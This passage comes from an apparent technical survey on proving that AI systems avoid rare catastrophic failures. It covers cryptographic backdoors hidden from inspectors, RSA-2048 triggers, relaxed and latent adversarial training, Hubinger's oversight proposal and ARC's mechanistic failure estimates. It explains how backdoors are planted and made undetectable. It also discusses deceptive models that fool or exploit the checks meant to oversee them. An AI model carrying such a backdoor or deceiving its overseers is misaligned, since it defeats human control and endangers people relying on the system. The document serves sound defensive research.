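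An attacker can also build such triggers deliberately. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company delivers an accurate classifier with a backdoor, a hidden way to change the decision on any application by altering a few details. Only someone with a secret key knows which details to alter.

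Their first construction uses digital signatures. The company adds a component that reads part of the input as a message and another part as its signature, and takes over the output if the signature is valid. Anyone can check a signature, but only the holder of the secret key can create one. Even an inspector who reads all the weights can't efficiently find an input on which the original and backdoored networks differ, and seeing many triggered inputs doesn't help the inspector make a new one. The construction works with any training procedure and assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert. It doesn't hide the signature checker, so the inspector may notice that something is wrong.

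The second construction is hidden even from an inspector with all the weights and training data. It applies to networks with one hidden layer whose first-layer weights stay at their random starting values. The company runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data but draws those random weights from a slightly different distribution that contains a secret direction. Adding the secret key to any input reverses every hidden feature and therefore the decision. One triggered input can reveal the key, so this backdoor is easy to copy once someone has seen it in use. To tell the altered weights from honest ones, an inspector would have to solve Continuous Learning With Errors, which is at least as hard as certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). A similar construction for ReLU networks with one hidden layer assumes the hardness of sparse PCA, the problem of finding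 a direction with few non-zero entries along which data vary unusually much.

Goldwasser and colleagues call such backdoors a significant obstacle to certifying robustness. Suppose the honest version of a training algorithm always produced networks with no failing input close to any normal one, while the backdoored version produced networks with a failing input close to every input. A sound verifier never certifies a backdoored network. If an efficient sound verifier often certified the honest networks, it could be used to tell the two kinds apart, which the theorem rules out. Such a verifier can therefore certify almost none of the honest networks.

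The theorem therefore limits completeness, not soundness, and only for training algorithms that allow this kind of backdoor. If a verifier proves that a network's label can't change within some distance, no backdoor in the network works within that distance, whoever trained it.

A customer can also protect against some backdoors without detecting them. Randomised smoothing removes a backdoor if the alteration that triggers it is much smaller than the noise, but an attacker who knows the noise level can design a backdoor that needs a larger alteration. For the second construction, the customer could supply the random numbers and require proof that the company used them. This is harder to arrange when the company also designs the training method.

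### Do the assumptions still hold?

AI systems made several discoveries in cryptography and complexity theory in late 2026, but none of the public ones overturns the assumptions behind these backdoors.

The signature construction needs only some one-way function, so breaking one signature scheme wouldn't refute the theorem. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis doesn't refute it either, because an algorithm can be faster than exponential and still much slower than polynomial. Factoring already had such algorithms.

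The assumption about lattices was challenged more directly on 30 November, when Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography. *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reports that one paper describes a quantum attack on two new encryption standards and that the other three support the security of lattice-based systems. A panel of cryptographers estimated that the attack would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations. It found no new attack for conventional computers and no quantum improvement against less structured lattices. Goldwasser and colleagues rely on general lattices, which have no special structure, so on this initial assessment their assumption still holds.

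Sparse PCA was always a weaker foundation. Its hardness is based on the hardness of planted clique, the problem of finding a hidden group of fully connected points in a random network. A known algorithm solves planted clique in about n^(log n) steps for n points, more than polynomial but far less than exponential. The assumption is only that no polynomial-time algorithm exists, and the new 3-SAT algorithm doesn't provide one.

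Two days after Anthropic's papers, the US National Security Agency (NSA) announced that AI companies had privately disclosed other discoveries, which affect some cryptography now in use. Paoletto (2026), in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*, notes that the agency did not specify which systems. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes Matthew Prince, the head of Cloudflare, telling people to assume that RSA and elliptic curves are affected. But in *An AI-found attack on lattice cryptography* (2026), a cryptographer infers that only 256-bit elliptic curves are weak, since the NSA still allows RSA during the transition. The same paper reports that, as of 5 December, there was no public record of anyone breaking encryption in practice.

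RSA-2048 therefore still works as an example. If someone factored it, testers could add the factors to their prompts, but a model's trigger could instead be the solution to another hard problem.

### When a defender can recover the trigger

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved a more encouraging result about attackers who work only through labels. Such an attacker adds training examples labelled according to a secret rule for what counts as a trigger, and the model has to learn the rule from those labels. A defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training and learn the rule too, and if the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker can't install it.

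Kaneko tested this on four language models with seven to nine billion parameters. The attack and the defender's reconstruction improved together as the number of examples grew when the secret was a single position in the text, but both stayed at chance when the secret made the rule as hard as a lattice problem.

The proof assumes that the defender has the weights and a representative set of triggered inputs, which is a strong assumption when nobody has seen the trigger. It doesn't cover attackers who write weights directly or tamper with the random numbers, as in the constructions of Goldwasser and colleagues. Nor does it cover a model that adopts the RSA-2048 trigger by itself during training.

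Christiano, Hilton and colleagues studied a different defence in *Backdoor Defense, Learnability and Obfuscation* (2025). Their defender only has to judge whether a given input is the trigger, without finding the trigger in advance. Their attacker can choose the network's function directly but has to use a randomly chosen trigger. If the class of functions is easy to learn, the defender can learn a fresh copy of the function from its behaviour on random inputs, then check whether the copy and the original disagree on the suspicious input.

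They proved that no efficient defence of this kind works in every case for general programs of polynomial size, assuming that one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. Indistinguishability obfuscation scrambles programs so that nobody can tell apart the results for two programs that compute the same function. Its best-supported constructions rely partly on special elliptic curves, so the undisclosed discoveries could matter here. A practical attack on curves of one size wouldn't refute the assumption, but a polynomial-time algorithm for curves of all sizes would undermine those constructions.

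### Widening the adversary's moves

Christiano responds to hard-to-find failures by giving the adversary more freedom. In ordinary adversarial training, the adversary has to produce an actual input. Showing that it can't succeed may require checking every input, and the number of inputs grows exponentially with their length. If the adversary may also offer things that no input could produce, attacks become easier to find, and a proof that none exists can become much shorter. In a linear relaxation, for example, the adversary may offer any list of values that satisfies the inequalities, and a few multipliers can prove that no such list scores high enough for the attack to succeed.

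He also mentions sum-of-squares proofs, in which the adversary offers a pseudodistribution. A pseudodistribution is a set of claimed averages for products of the variables, such as the average of xy. The averages must pass certain tests that all real averages pass, including that the average of any square is at least zero, but they don't have to come from a real distribution.

For example, suppose a system has 101 switches, x₁ to x₁₀₁, each set to +1 or −1, and it fails if more than 2,600 pairs of switches disagree. Checking every setting would mean checking 2¹⁰¹ of them, or about 2.5 × 10³⁰. But a square can't be negative, so

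(x₁ + x₂ + … + x₁₀₁)² ≥ 0.

Each xᵢ² is 1, so expanding the square shows that the pairwise products sum to at least −50.5. A pair's product is 1 if it agrees and −1 if it disagrees. There are 5,050 pairs, so this proves that at most (5,050 + 50.5)/2 = 2,550.25 of them disagree in any setting of the xᵢ.

The adversary does best by claiming that each pair's product averages −1/100, which gives 2,550.25 disagreements. No real distribution can match this, because a real setting has at most 2,550. The relaxation overstates the maximum by only a quarter of a pair, so the certificate still works. The semidefinite relaxation of ReLU networks uses the same idea.

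Verification requires a formal definition of C, and nobody has one for "the agent betrayed its operators". Christiano suggests starting with an external judge that can recognise catastrophes and extending it to judge the adversary's wider set of moves. He acknowledges that the result would have a "subtle statistical interpretation" and would not be a traditional certificate.

### Malign and benign failures

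Christiano narrows the problem further by focusing on malign failures, in which a model uses its intelligence to do something actively harmful. Benign failures are mistakes, such as misreading an unusual road sign. They can still kill people, but they don't involve a competent plan to cause harm.

Gradient descent, the usual training method, only makes a part of the network intelligent if that part does something useful on the training data. Christiano concludes that a malign failure must use machinery that also runs during training, though under other conditions. An inspector might therefore find the machinery by studying the model on ordinary training inputs, without producing the trigger. The RSA-2048 model, for example, has to check every input for the factors, including inputs that don't contain them.

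One commenter objected that this seemed to assume the model wouldn't generalise well beyond its training data. Christiano replied that he meant only that the intelligent parts must do something during training. The argument doesn't apply to a backdoor someone wrote directly into the weights, because gradient descent didn't create it.

The distinction can also be unclear. If a system learns human preferences slightly wrongly and then searches for the strategy that best satisfies them, a small error can direct a lot of intelligence towards the wrong goal. In Redwood's task, by contrast, a classifier could let an injury through just by misunderstanding the story. In a follow-up, Ziegler recommends tasks in which only a capable model can cause the catastrophe, so that avoiding it should be easy for a model with the right incentives.

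### Pseudo-inputs

Christiano proposed applying the wider search to language models by using pseudo-inputs, which describe situations without specifying complete inputs. For example, the adversary could offer "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048", and an overseer could examine the model and judge how it would behave without anyone having to factor the number.

Christiano set two requirements. It must remain easy enough for the model to behave acceptably on every pseudo-input, and if the model behaves unacceptably on any pseudo-input, the adversary must be able to find such a pseudo-input easily.

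These requirements conflict because allowing more descriptions helps the adversary, but some descriptions are unfair to the model. For example, "a distribution over inputs that would cause the agent to want to kill everyone" describes a bad outcome by definition, so no model could behave well on it. Christiano therefore wanted to restrict which descriptions count.

### Hubinger's formula

Hubinger replaces that restriction with probabilities, so that an absurd description has little influence because the situation is unlikely to arise. A description a is now a condition that an input either meets or doesn't. Hubinger approximates the probability of failure in use as

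P(failure) ≈ max over a of P(a) · P(failure | a),

where P(a) is the probability that an input meets the description. Training then penalises the model by the value of the product for the description the adversary chooses.

Each product is the probability that an input both meets the description and causes a failure:

P(a) · P(failure | a) = P(a and failure) ≤ P(failure).

The two sides are equal exactly when failures outside the description have probability zero, which is always true if failure implies a. The maximum is therefore a lower bound on the failure rate. A large value shows that the model is dangerous, but a small value does not by itself show that the failure rate is low.

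For example, suppose a model has 1,000 unrelated triggers, each occurring in use with probability 10⁻⁸, so its failure rate is 10⁻⁵. If each description covers only one trigger, the maximum is 10⁻⁸, a thousand times too low.

The formula can give an upper bound if someone proves that a known list of k descriptions covers every failure. The failure rate is then at most the sum of the k products, and so at most k times the largest one. In the example, this gives 1,000 × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁻⁵, which is correct.

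The description "any input" covers every failure by itself, and its product is P(failure), the quantity the developers wanted to know in the first place. As Hubinger recognises, the work can't be avoided. It falls to the adversary if the description is precise, and to whoever estimates the probabilities if it is vague.

Those estimates must also be reliable upper bounds. Suppose one in a million inputs in deployment contains the factors of RSA-2048, and the model always fails on those inputs. An overseer who finds the multiplication check in the network can calculate a penalty of 10⁻⁶ without knowing the factors. But if the overseer misses the check, they may estimate the conditional probability as near zero, which makes the penalty negligible even though the model is just as dangerous.

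### Proposing, checking and self-oversight

A commenter on Hubinger's post objected that proposing something is usually much harder than checking it. The adversary has to propose a dangerous situation in advance, while the model only has to recognise it when it arrives, and may not "know" beforehand that it would misbehave there. According to the commenter, Hubinger replied by pointing to one of the post's hard cases, a model that would become deceptive only if it had more time to think or learned something new. The commenter suggested that, apart from that case, a model may be able to misbehave in a situation only if it has already thought of it. If so, an adversary who can read the model's internals would have less work to do.

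The commenter's suggestion works for a model with an explicit plan, but not for a signature backdoor, which recognises valid signatures without containing any. It also leaves Hubinger's hard case unsolved.

A more basic difficulty is that the model helps oversee itself. In Hubinger's proposal, the adversary, the judge and the source of the probabilities are all amplified versions of the model, such as a human who can consult it. If the model is untrustworthy, its answers about itself may be too. Hubinger suggests keeping humans involved and using an earlier, trusted version of the model as the overseer. If that version finds a problem, it can use binary search on the training history to find where the problem began, and training can restart from just before that point. With a million saved steps, this takes about 20 checks. The method works only if oversight begins before the model can deceive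 its overseer and the bad behaviour stays detectable once it appears.

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) argues that a system is more likely to exploit its overseer if the overseer's output provides the training signal. Relaxed adversarial training works this way. Exploitation is less likely if the system's training goal is largely independent of the overseer's output, for instance if the overseer is a tool that only inspects the network's internals.

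Another commenter similarly worried that training on an acceptability check could produce a model that passes the check without being acceptable. Hubinger agreed that this was one of the main concerns, but argued that the check only has to work before the model becomes deceptive, so developers face ordinary overfitting rather than a model trying to fool the check. He hoped to use the check to enforce some easily verified property that rules out deception, which again depends on catching the problem early.

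Hubinger's overseer is also meant to distrust a model by default and approve it only if the overseer can see that it would have noticed any unacceptable behaviour. This reduces the risk of false approval, but the overseer will also reject harmless models that nobody understands. Hubinger therefore thinks the most critical condition is that some competitive model is transparent enough to pass, though nobody has shown that such a model exists.

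### Latent adversarial training

Latent adversarial training lets an adversary change a network's activations, the numbers its units produce while processing an input. The network M can be split into an early part g and a late part k, so that M(x) = k(g(x)). Unlike an ordinary adversary, which changes the input x, a latent adversary keeps x fixed and searches for a change δ to the activations g(x), of length at most r, that makes k(g(x) + δ) fail. Developers then train the network to behave well despite this change.

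If the RSA-2048 model has a unit that activates when the input contains the factors, the adversary can activate that unit directly. The adversary must not be able to change activations in the last few layers, where it could make almost any model produce almost any output. Its changes to earlier layers also need limits, because an extreme change can make even a safe model fail.

Casper and colleagues tested the method in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (2024), on image classifiers, text classifiers and text generators. One task used Redwood's injury data. The latent version usually did better than ordinary adversarial training, both on normal inputs and against backdoors and attacks that the training hadn't included.

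Sheshadri and colleagues obtained stronger results with language models in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024). Their adversary changed the model's activations to produce a specific kind of bad behaviour, such as answering a harmful request, instead of just making good behaviour less likely. The trained models resisted jailbreaks better than models from a strong earlier method that used orders of magnitude more compute. The training also removed backdoors more effectively than standard safety training, even without information about the trigger.

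The backdoor result is the most relevant to the RSA-2048 case, because it shows that developers can sometimes remove a failure without producing the input that causes it. But the researchers knew what the bad behaviour looked like, and their evidence that it was gone came from tests with known triggers.

The lattice backdoor of Goldwasser and colleagues shows where the method can fail. Its key reverses every hidden feature at once, and a latent adversary with a small r can't change the activations that much. With a large enough r, the adversary can reverse the features of an honest network too, so its success wouldn't show that the network has a backdoor.

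### Are these sound relaxations?

A sound and useful relaxation must include every real possibility, never score a failure too low, come with a proved bound, and still let good systems pass. The table applies these four conditions to both methods.

| Condition | Pseudo-inputs | Latent attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Includes every real possibility | Only if the descriptions cover all of X | Not with the small changes used in practice |
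| Never scores a failure too low | Not established | Yes if C judges the outputs, but training uses a stand-in |
| Has a proved bound | No | No |
| Lets useful systems pass | Unknown | Yes for small changes, unknown for larger ones |

Pseudo-inputs can easily meet the first condition, because a description can specify one exact input. Scoring them is harder. An overseer's judgement can be wrong in either direction, and Hubinger's maximum can be too low even if every probability is exact. The adversary's failure to find a bad description also doesn't prove that none exists.

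Whether a latent attack covers an undiscovered failure depends on r, the limit on the size of the change δ. Take a training input x₀ and a failing input x that nobody has found. The adversary can reproduce the activations of x by choosing δ = g(x) − g(x₀), but only if this δ is no longer than r. Without knowing x, developers can't tell how large r must be. If they allow every possible change, any network whose late part k can produce a harmful output will fail, including many that never produce one on real inputs.

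The missing proof is easier to imagine for latent attacks than for pseudo-inputs. Developers could choose a set of activations that provably contains everything the early layers can produce from X, then use linear bounds or exact search to show that the late layers never fail on that set. This would be an ordinary relaxation of the whole network, so it would have the same difficulties with tightness and size and would still need a precise C. Latent adversarial training might tighten the bounds by making the late layers less sensitive, but neither of the 2024 papers attempted such a proof.

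## Failure estimates computed from a network's weights

ARC hopes to use the weights of a network M to calculate how often it fails, without finding an input on which it fails. The calculation starts with a probability distribution over inputs and approximates the distribution of values this produces in each layer in turn. If the failure check C is also a network, its layers come after those of M, and the final distribution gives an estimate of the probability that C returns 1. An estimate deduced from the weights in this way is called a mechanistic estimate.

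### The presumption of independence

The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives a simple example. Suppose C returns 1 only if the output meets three conditions, each with probability 10⁻⁶, and an analysis of the network shows that the three are independent. The failure rate is then 10⁻¹⁸. Ordinary testing would need about 10¹⁸ runs to see a failure, but about three million runs are enough to roughly estimate the three probabilities.

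Proving independence will rarely be possible in a real network. ARC's methods instead treat quantities as independent unless there is a known reason to think they are related, and revise the estimate when someone finds such a reason. *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) describes this approach.

This gives an estimate, not a bound, because it presumes that the three conditions are independent. With the same separate probabilities, the failure rate could be 10⁻⁶, a trillion times higher than the estimate, if the conditions always occur together, or zero if two of them can never occur together. The separate probabilities therefore guarantee only that the rate is at most 10⁻⁶. A sound relaxation has to allow for every way the conditions might be related, so it gives this same upper bound.

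### Mean, covariance and cumulant propagation

Mean propagation tracks only the average value of each neuron and treats the neurons as independent. Covariance propagation models each layer as a multivariate normal distribution, so it also tracks how much each neuron varies and how each pair varies together.

The tiny network h(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) shows why covariances between neurons matter. When x has a standard normal distribution, each neuron's output has a mean of 0.40 and a variance of 0.34. A method that treats the two outputs as independent adds the variances. If h is then modeled as normal with that total variance, the estimated failure rate (h > 2.5) is about 0.1%. Covariance propagation gives a covariance of 0.34 as well, so the variance of h is 0.34 + 0.34 − 2 × 0.34 = 0, and the estimated failure rate is correctly zero.

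Covariance propagation can still be badly wrong about rare events. If x is standard normal, the output of a single ReLU applied to x exceeds 3 with probability 0.00135. A normal distribution with the same mean (0.40) and variance (0.34) as the output gives a probability of 0.000004, about 300 times too low, because it misses the long upper tail.

Cumulant propagation adds corrections for this. Cumulants are numbers that summarise a distribution. The first-order cumulants are the means, and the second-order ones are the variances and covariances. Those of third and higher order measure departures from a normal distribution, for which they are all zero. The method tracks cumulants up to some order K:

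1. Start with the cumulants of the inputs. For independent standard normal inputs, the variances are 1 and all the others are 0.
2. At each weighted sum, calculate the new cumulants exactly from the old ones.
3. At each ReLU, replace the function with a series of polynomials chosen to fit well under a normal distribution. Use the first few terms to estimate the new cumulants up to order K, and drop the rest.
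4. Repeat until the last layer, and read off the mean of the output.

This approximation works best in wide networks with random weights. Each neuron adds up many earlier outputs, and such sums are approximately normally distributed, so the dropped cumulants are small.

### The matching sampling principle

In 2025 ARC adopted the goal of doing at least as well as random sampling for any network. Let M_θ be a network with weights θ, where the failure check is part of the network. The matching sampling principle is the conjecture that every architecture has an estimator G that meets this goal. G receives the weights, a tolerance ε and an explanation π of the network's structure, which can be at most a constant factor longer than the weights.

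- G takes time at most proportional to Time(M_θ)/ε², where Time(M_θ) is the time for one run.
- Its squared error is at most ε² times the variance of the network's output.
- It is mechanistic.

The first two conditions describe sampling with 1/ε² runs, because the average of N runs has an expected squared error of the variance divided by N. In this first version, however, π could simply contain the answer. ARC therefore gives the network a second input c, called the context, and requires accuracy on average over random contexts:

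E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² · E_c[Var_x(M_θ(c, x))].

An explanation of limited length can't list the answer for every context.

An estimator that is only as accurate as sampling is not accurate enough for rare failures. If the failure rate is 10⁻⁹ and the estimator gets the time needed for a million runs, its estimate can be off by about 3 × 10⁻⁸ and still match sampling. That error is thirty times the true rate, so an estimate of zero would pass. ARC hopes that an estimator that matches sampling on every network will do much better on networks with a lot of structure, which should include trained ones.

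The principle is also only a claim that a good explanation exists. In a more practical version, a second algorithm builds π while the network trains, and takes about as long as the training. ARC considers doubling the computation a small sacrifice for avoiding catastrophe. G doesn't have to check that π is true, and requiring this would multiply the time allowed by the number of weights. The explanation is therefore not a certificate, and anyone who uses the estimate has to trust the process that produced π.

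### What "mechanistic" means

Ordinary sampling meets the first two conditions on average, so the conjecture is substantive only because of the third, that the estimator be mechanistic. ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic". Loosely, a mechanistic estimator derives its answer from the network's structure, without assuming that unexamined behaviour resembles examined behaviour.

For example, suppose a simple argument gives 0 as an estimate of a network's average output, but 100 runs on different inputs all give 1. Sampling would estimate the average as 1. A mechanistic estimator would give 100/2ⁿ, where 2ⁿ is the number of possible inputs, because no structural argument shows that the other inputs behave the same way. If the network always outputs 1, ARC expects a short explanation to exist. But if 1 means failure and nobody has found that explanation, a system that always fails gets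 an estimated failure rate close to zero.

Both estimates use the same 100 runs and differ only in what they divide by, so a definition can't just forbid running the network. It can't forbid randomness either, since ARC's later overview allows an estimator to choose at random which parts of a system to examine, as long as it doesn't assume that the rest is similar. ARC also suggests breaking a network into simple pieces that can't "conspire" with one another, but this too is informal.

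### Results on wide random networks

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, May 2026) proves that cumulant propagation can beat sampling at estimating the average output of a particular network given its weights. The proof covers one class of multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), networks in which every neuron feeds into every neuron of the next layer. These have n neurons per layer, random normally distributed weights, and standard normal inputs.

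One run of a network of width n takes about n² operations, so sampling to a mean squared error of ε² takes time proportional to n²/ε². The paper's best algorithm takes time proportional to n/ε², which is faster by a factor of n. The proof assumes a fixed number of layers, polynomial activation functions instead of ReLU, and a target ε² that shrinks at least as fast as 1/n². For looser targets, the paper proves only that the basic version of the algorithm matches sampling.

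The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* also tests ReLU networks with a width of 256. With four hidden layers, the best algorithms beat sampling at computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. With two hidden layers, the advantage was a factor of around 1,000. With eight, the algorithms did worse than sampling once they tracked cumulants up to fourth order. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. The algorithms often took longer to run than sampling, according to the paper, because nobody had seriously optimised the code for real hardware.

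The test most relevant to safety replaced the final ReLU with a check for whether its input exceeded 3. A third-order version of the algorithm used about as much computation as drawing N = 5,695 samples. Sampling does worse than guessing zero when the probability is below 1/N, here about 1 in 5,700. The algorithm's relative error was under 30% for probabilities 100 times lower, about two in a million, and it beat every baseline until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times below 1/N.

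All these errors are averages over random networks, so the theorem allows a few networks to have much larger errors, though by Markov's inequality at most 1% can have a squared error more than 100 times the average. The theorem gives no guarantee for a trained network, whose weights are not drawn at random. Some high-order cumulants may matter a great deal in a trained network, and the algorithm would drop them.

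The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* describes methods that roughly match or beat sampling, up to logarithmic factors, for random 3-SAT formulas and for the probability that every output neuron of a random one-layer network is active. The method does less well on the permanent of a random matrix of zeros and ones, which is a sum of products similar to a determinant.

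### The estimation contest

In 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) and AIcrowd, a platform for machine-learning contests, invited others to improve on these algorithms. Contestants could use any method to estimate the average outputs of random ReLU networks within a fixed computing budget. In *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, the organisers wrote that they strongly expected the best possible algorithm to avoid sampling altogether.

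The warm-up networks had eight layers, and the leading entries appeared to be variants of ARC's third-order method combined with trained networks. Phase 1 used 32 layers, and the best methods tended to be variants of sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026). For Phase 2, which closed on 17 October, the organisers halved the depth to 16 layers and raised the width from 256 to 1,024 to make cumulant methods more competitive.

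*A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026), a participant's survey of the entries written with the help of a language model, shows that the winning approach was not plain sampling. It describes entries that replaced random inputs with carefully spaced ones and skipped neurons that rarely or never fired in a small pilot run. One team cut the cumulant method's error at layer 32 by 77%, but the remaining error was still about eight times that of a good set of spaced inputs. The same team reduced the error of a sampled estimate by about 18% by correcting it with an analytical calculation of the first nine layers. In deep networks, reading the weights was therefore useful mainly as a supplement to running them.

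### Small trained networks

ARC compares its plan to a proof by induction. The base case is explaining a random network, since every network starts with random weights. The inductive step would update the explanation after each step of training. In its overview, ARC acknowledges that it doesn't have "a single non-trivial problem of this type" that it fully understands, and says continued failure would be "a huge red flag".

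*AlgZoo*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), shows how hard it is to analyze trained networks, even tiny ones. Its networks are trained on simple tasks, such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. For a network with ten parameters and sequences of two numbers, the researchers worked out from the weights that it errs on about one in 13,000 inputs, which closely matches its measured error rate. For a network with 32 parameters, their estimates were roughly as efficient as sampling. The next network they studied closely has 432 parameters and is right 95.3% of the time. They worked out what several of its neurons do, but couldn't turn this into an estimate of its accuracy that competes with sampling. ARC would consider such an estimate a major breakthrough.

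### When two layers compute the same bit

Layer-by-layer methods can fail even on a simple network. ARC gives an example with a function b(x) that outputs 0 on half of all inputs and 1 on the other half, and is so complicated that it looks random. The first layer outputs x and y = b(x). The second layer computes b(x) again and outputs 1 if the result equals y. The two always match, so the network always outputs 1.

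A layer-by-layer model can't represent how y depends on x, so it treats y as an independent coin flip. At the second layer it treats b(x) as another coin flip, so it estimates that the two match with probability 0.5, when in fact they always match. If a network fails when 20 different bits of this kind all match their copies, the same method estimates a failure probability of about one in a million, even though the network always fails.

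ARC hopes to fix this by modelling all the layers together, so that one coin flip stands for both copies of the bit. But if the model includes only combinations of values that real inputs produce, its estimate is the exact failure rate for some distribution of inputs. The estimate can then be above zero only if that distribution includes a failing input, which may be infeasible to find. If the model also includes impossible combinations, a network that checks its own values for consistency can make the estimate arbitrarily wrong.

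ARC therefore suggests tracking summary numbers that might not match any real distribution, much like the pseudodistributions in sum-of-squares proofs. Those proofs give bounds because they cover every pseudodistribution that passes the tests. An estimate based on a single set of summary numbers doesn't cover the other possibilities, so it doesn't guarantee a bound.

### The 3-SAT argument

No efficient method can estimate every failure rate accurately unless P = NP. ARC gives the example of a model that fails whenever its input satisfies a 3-SAT formula F, so its failure rate on random inputs is the share of assignments that satisfy F. ARC argues that estimates can still be good enough.

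A clause with three different variables is true for seven of their eight possible settings. If the clauses were independent, a formula with m clauses would be true with probability (7/8)ᵐ. For 100 variables and 500 clauses, this is about 10⁻²⁹, which corresponds to about 13 satisfying assignments out of 2¹⁰⁰. Most random formulas of this kind have none, and a few have very many. The estimate is therefore wrong for almost every individual formula but exactly right on average over random ones. If the formula was chosen at random and nobody can tell whether it has no satisfying assignments or very many, (7/8)ᵐ is a reasonable estimate.

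Known structure can improve the estimate. Suppose 20 clauses all contain the same variable, never negated, and share no other variables. Treating the clauses as independent gives (7/8)²⁰, or about 7%. But half of all assignments make the shared variable true, which satisfies all 20 clauses, so the actual probability is just over 50%.

If training selected F because it has many solutions, an estimate that treats F as random will be very inaccurate. ARC replies that training found F, so the information needed for a better estimate could be obtained with no more computation than training used. It hopes to start with an estimate that treats the network as random and update that estimate as training adds structure. The result would only have to be accurate enough to distinguish a model that sometimes deliberately causes harm from one that doesn't. ARC expects this difference to be large, because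 catastrophic actions are too complex for a model to take by chance.

This argument, like Christiano's about malign failures, doesn't cover a backdoor that someone wrote into the weights after training, unless the estimator also has a record of that change.

### Criticism from a former ARC researcher

A former ARC researcher criticised the programme in the essay *Low probability estimation* (Hilton's talk has the same title). One objection is that some of the relevant facts aren't in the weights. Suppose a model behaves catastrophically when a prompt is extremely untrue, unnecessary and unkind, and each property appears in 2 of 10,000 prompts. If the properties were independent, the probability of all three occurring together would be 8 × 10⁻¹². But unkind prompts may well tend to be untrue too, and only data about real prompts can show how strong that tendency is.

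According to the essay, ARC usually answers that its estimates only need to be as good as what the model "knows". The former researcher couldn't work out what this means in a year at ARC. If it means the probability that a scheming model assigns to its own trigger, then extracting it is the old problem of getting a model to reveal its beliefs, and propagating distributions doesn't obviously help. In its later overview, ARC instead accepts learning about the inputs from samples, because nature hasn't been optimised to fool people, as the model may have been in training. ARC had spent very little time on this problem.

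The essay also gives a reason to doubt that anyone could build a distribution that includes the trigger. Any distribution that developers construct before someone factors RSA-2048 would give the factors an astronomically small probability, and training against such a small number would have no effect. In his talk, Hilton suggested defining distributions indirectly, for instance as all inputs that a hash function maps to a long string of zeros. Such a definition resembles a pseudo-input. He also suggested randomising details such as the names in a fake news article dated 2032, so that some versions might convince the model. Neither suggestion includes a method for making the estimate reliable.

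The former researcher's biggest worry was that the estimates might not work at all. One example was estimating the probability that a chatbot given ten random English words writes at least 100 words and ends with "I want to kill you". The response could reach that ending in a huge number of unlikely ways, and the former researcher saw no hope of adding up their probabilities. When the essay appeared, ARC's main experimental result was Wu and Hilton's comparison, in which importance sampling did better. The results on random networks partly answer the objection that these methods can't beat sampling, but they provide little evidence about chatbots.

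### Proofs of average accuracy

Another approach uses the weights to prove a bound. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal and colleagues proved lower bounds on the average accuracy of small transformers trained to find the largest number in a sequence. Sequences of four numbers, each with 64 possible values, give about 16.8 million inputs. The longest proof runs the model on all of them and gives its exact accuracy. A shorter proof uses an account of how the model works, namely that it pays most attention to the largest number and copies it to the output. This lets the proof group many inputs together and assume the worst case in each group.

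"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" compared 102 proof strategies on models from 151 training runs. Shorter proofs generally gave looser bounds because they had to assume the worst about more of the model, but proofs based on a more faithful account of the model's mechanism gave tighter ones. The main obstacle was small errors with no apparent pattern. Suppose an account of a model leaves out 10,000 effects, each of which could change a score by up to 0.01 in either direction. A proof must allow for a total change of 100 unless it can show that the effects partly cancel. If they are independent and average out to zero, the total is typically 1 or less, and a mechanistic estimate can assume this without proving it.

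*Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* (Wilson Wu and colleagues, 2024) later extended the method to small networks trained to combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. Its proofs ran three times faster than checking every input and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. Explanations from earlier papers were too incomplete to give any useful bound.

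Accuracy bounds proved from a network's weights are average-case guarantees with no sampling error, for a distribution that the researchers specified exactly. A proved accuracy of 95% still allows a failure rate of up to 5%. Lowering that limit to one in a billion would require a proof that explains almost everything about the model's behaviour.

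## From certified input regions to systems that never behave unacceptably

*Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) sets the goal of proving that a network's output is acceptable for every input x in a region X. Such a proof covers only one run of the network at a time. A network that controls the pump on a pipe runs repeatedly, and each output changes the pressure it reads next. To prove that the pipe never bursts, engineers also need a model of how the pump and pipe respond, a property that covers every moment of use, and a failure check that catches the outcomes people care about.

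### How a proof about one step can cover every later step

Suppose a small network adjusts the temperature of a tank once a minute. Let x be the difference from the target temperature in degrees. Without control, x grows by 20% a minute. The network outputs a correction

u = 0.7·ReLU(−x) − 0.7·ReLU(x),

and the weather adds a disturbance w of at most 0.3 degrees in either direction. A minute later, the difference is

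x′ = 1.2x + u + w.

The system fails if the temperature is ever 2 degrees or more from the target.

For x between −1 and 1, a verifier can easily prove that u lies between −0.7 and 0.7. Adding the largest value of each term gives x′ ≤ 1.2 + 0.7 + 0.3 = 2.2, which doesn't rule out failure. This bound is loose because it pairs the highest temperature with the strongest heating, although the network always pushes x back towards zero. If the verifier instead applies the triangle relaxation to the whole formula for x′, it uses the same x in every term and gets x′ ≤ 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8. By symmetry, x′ is also at least −0.8.

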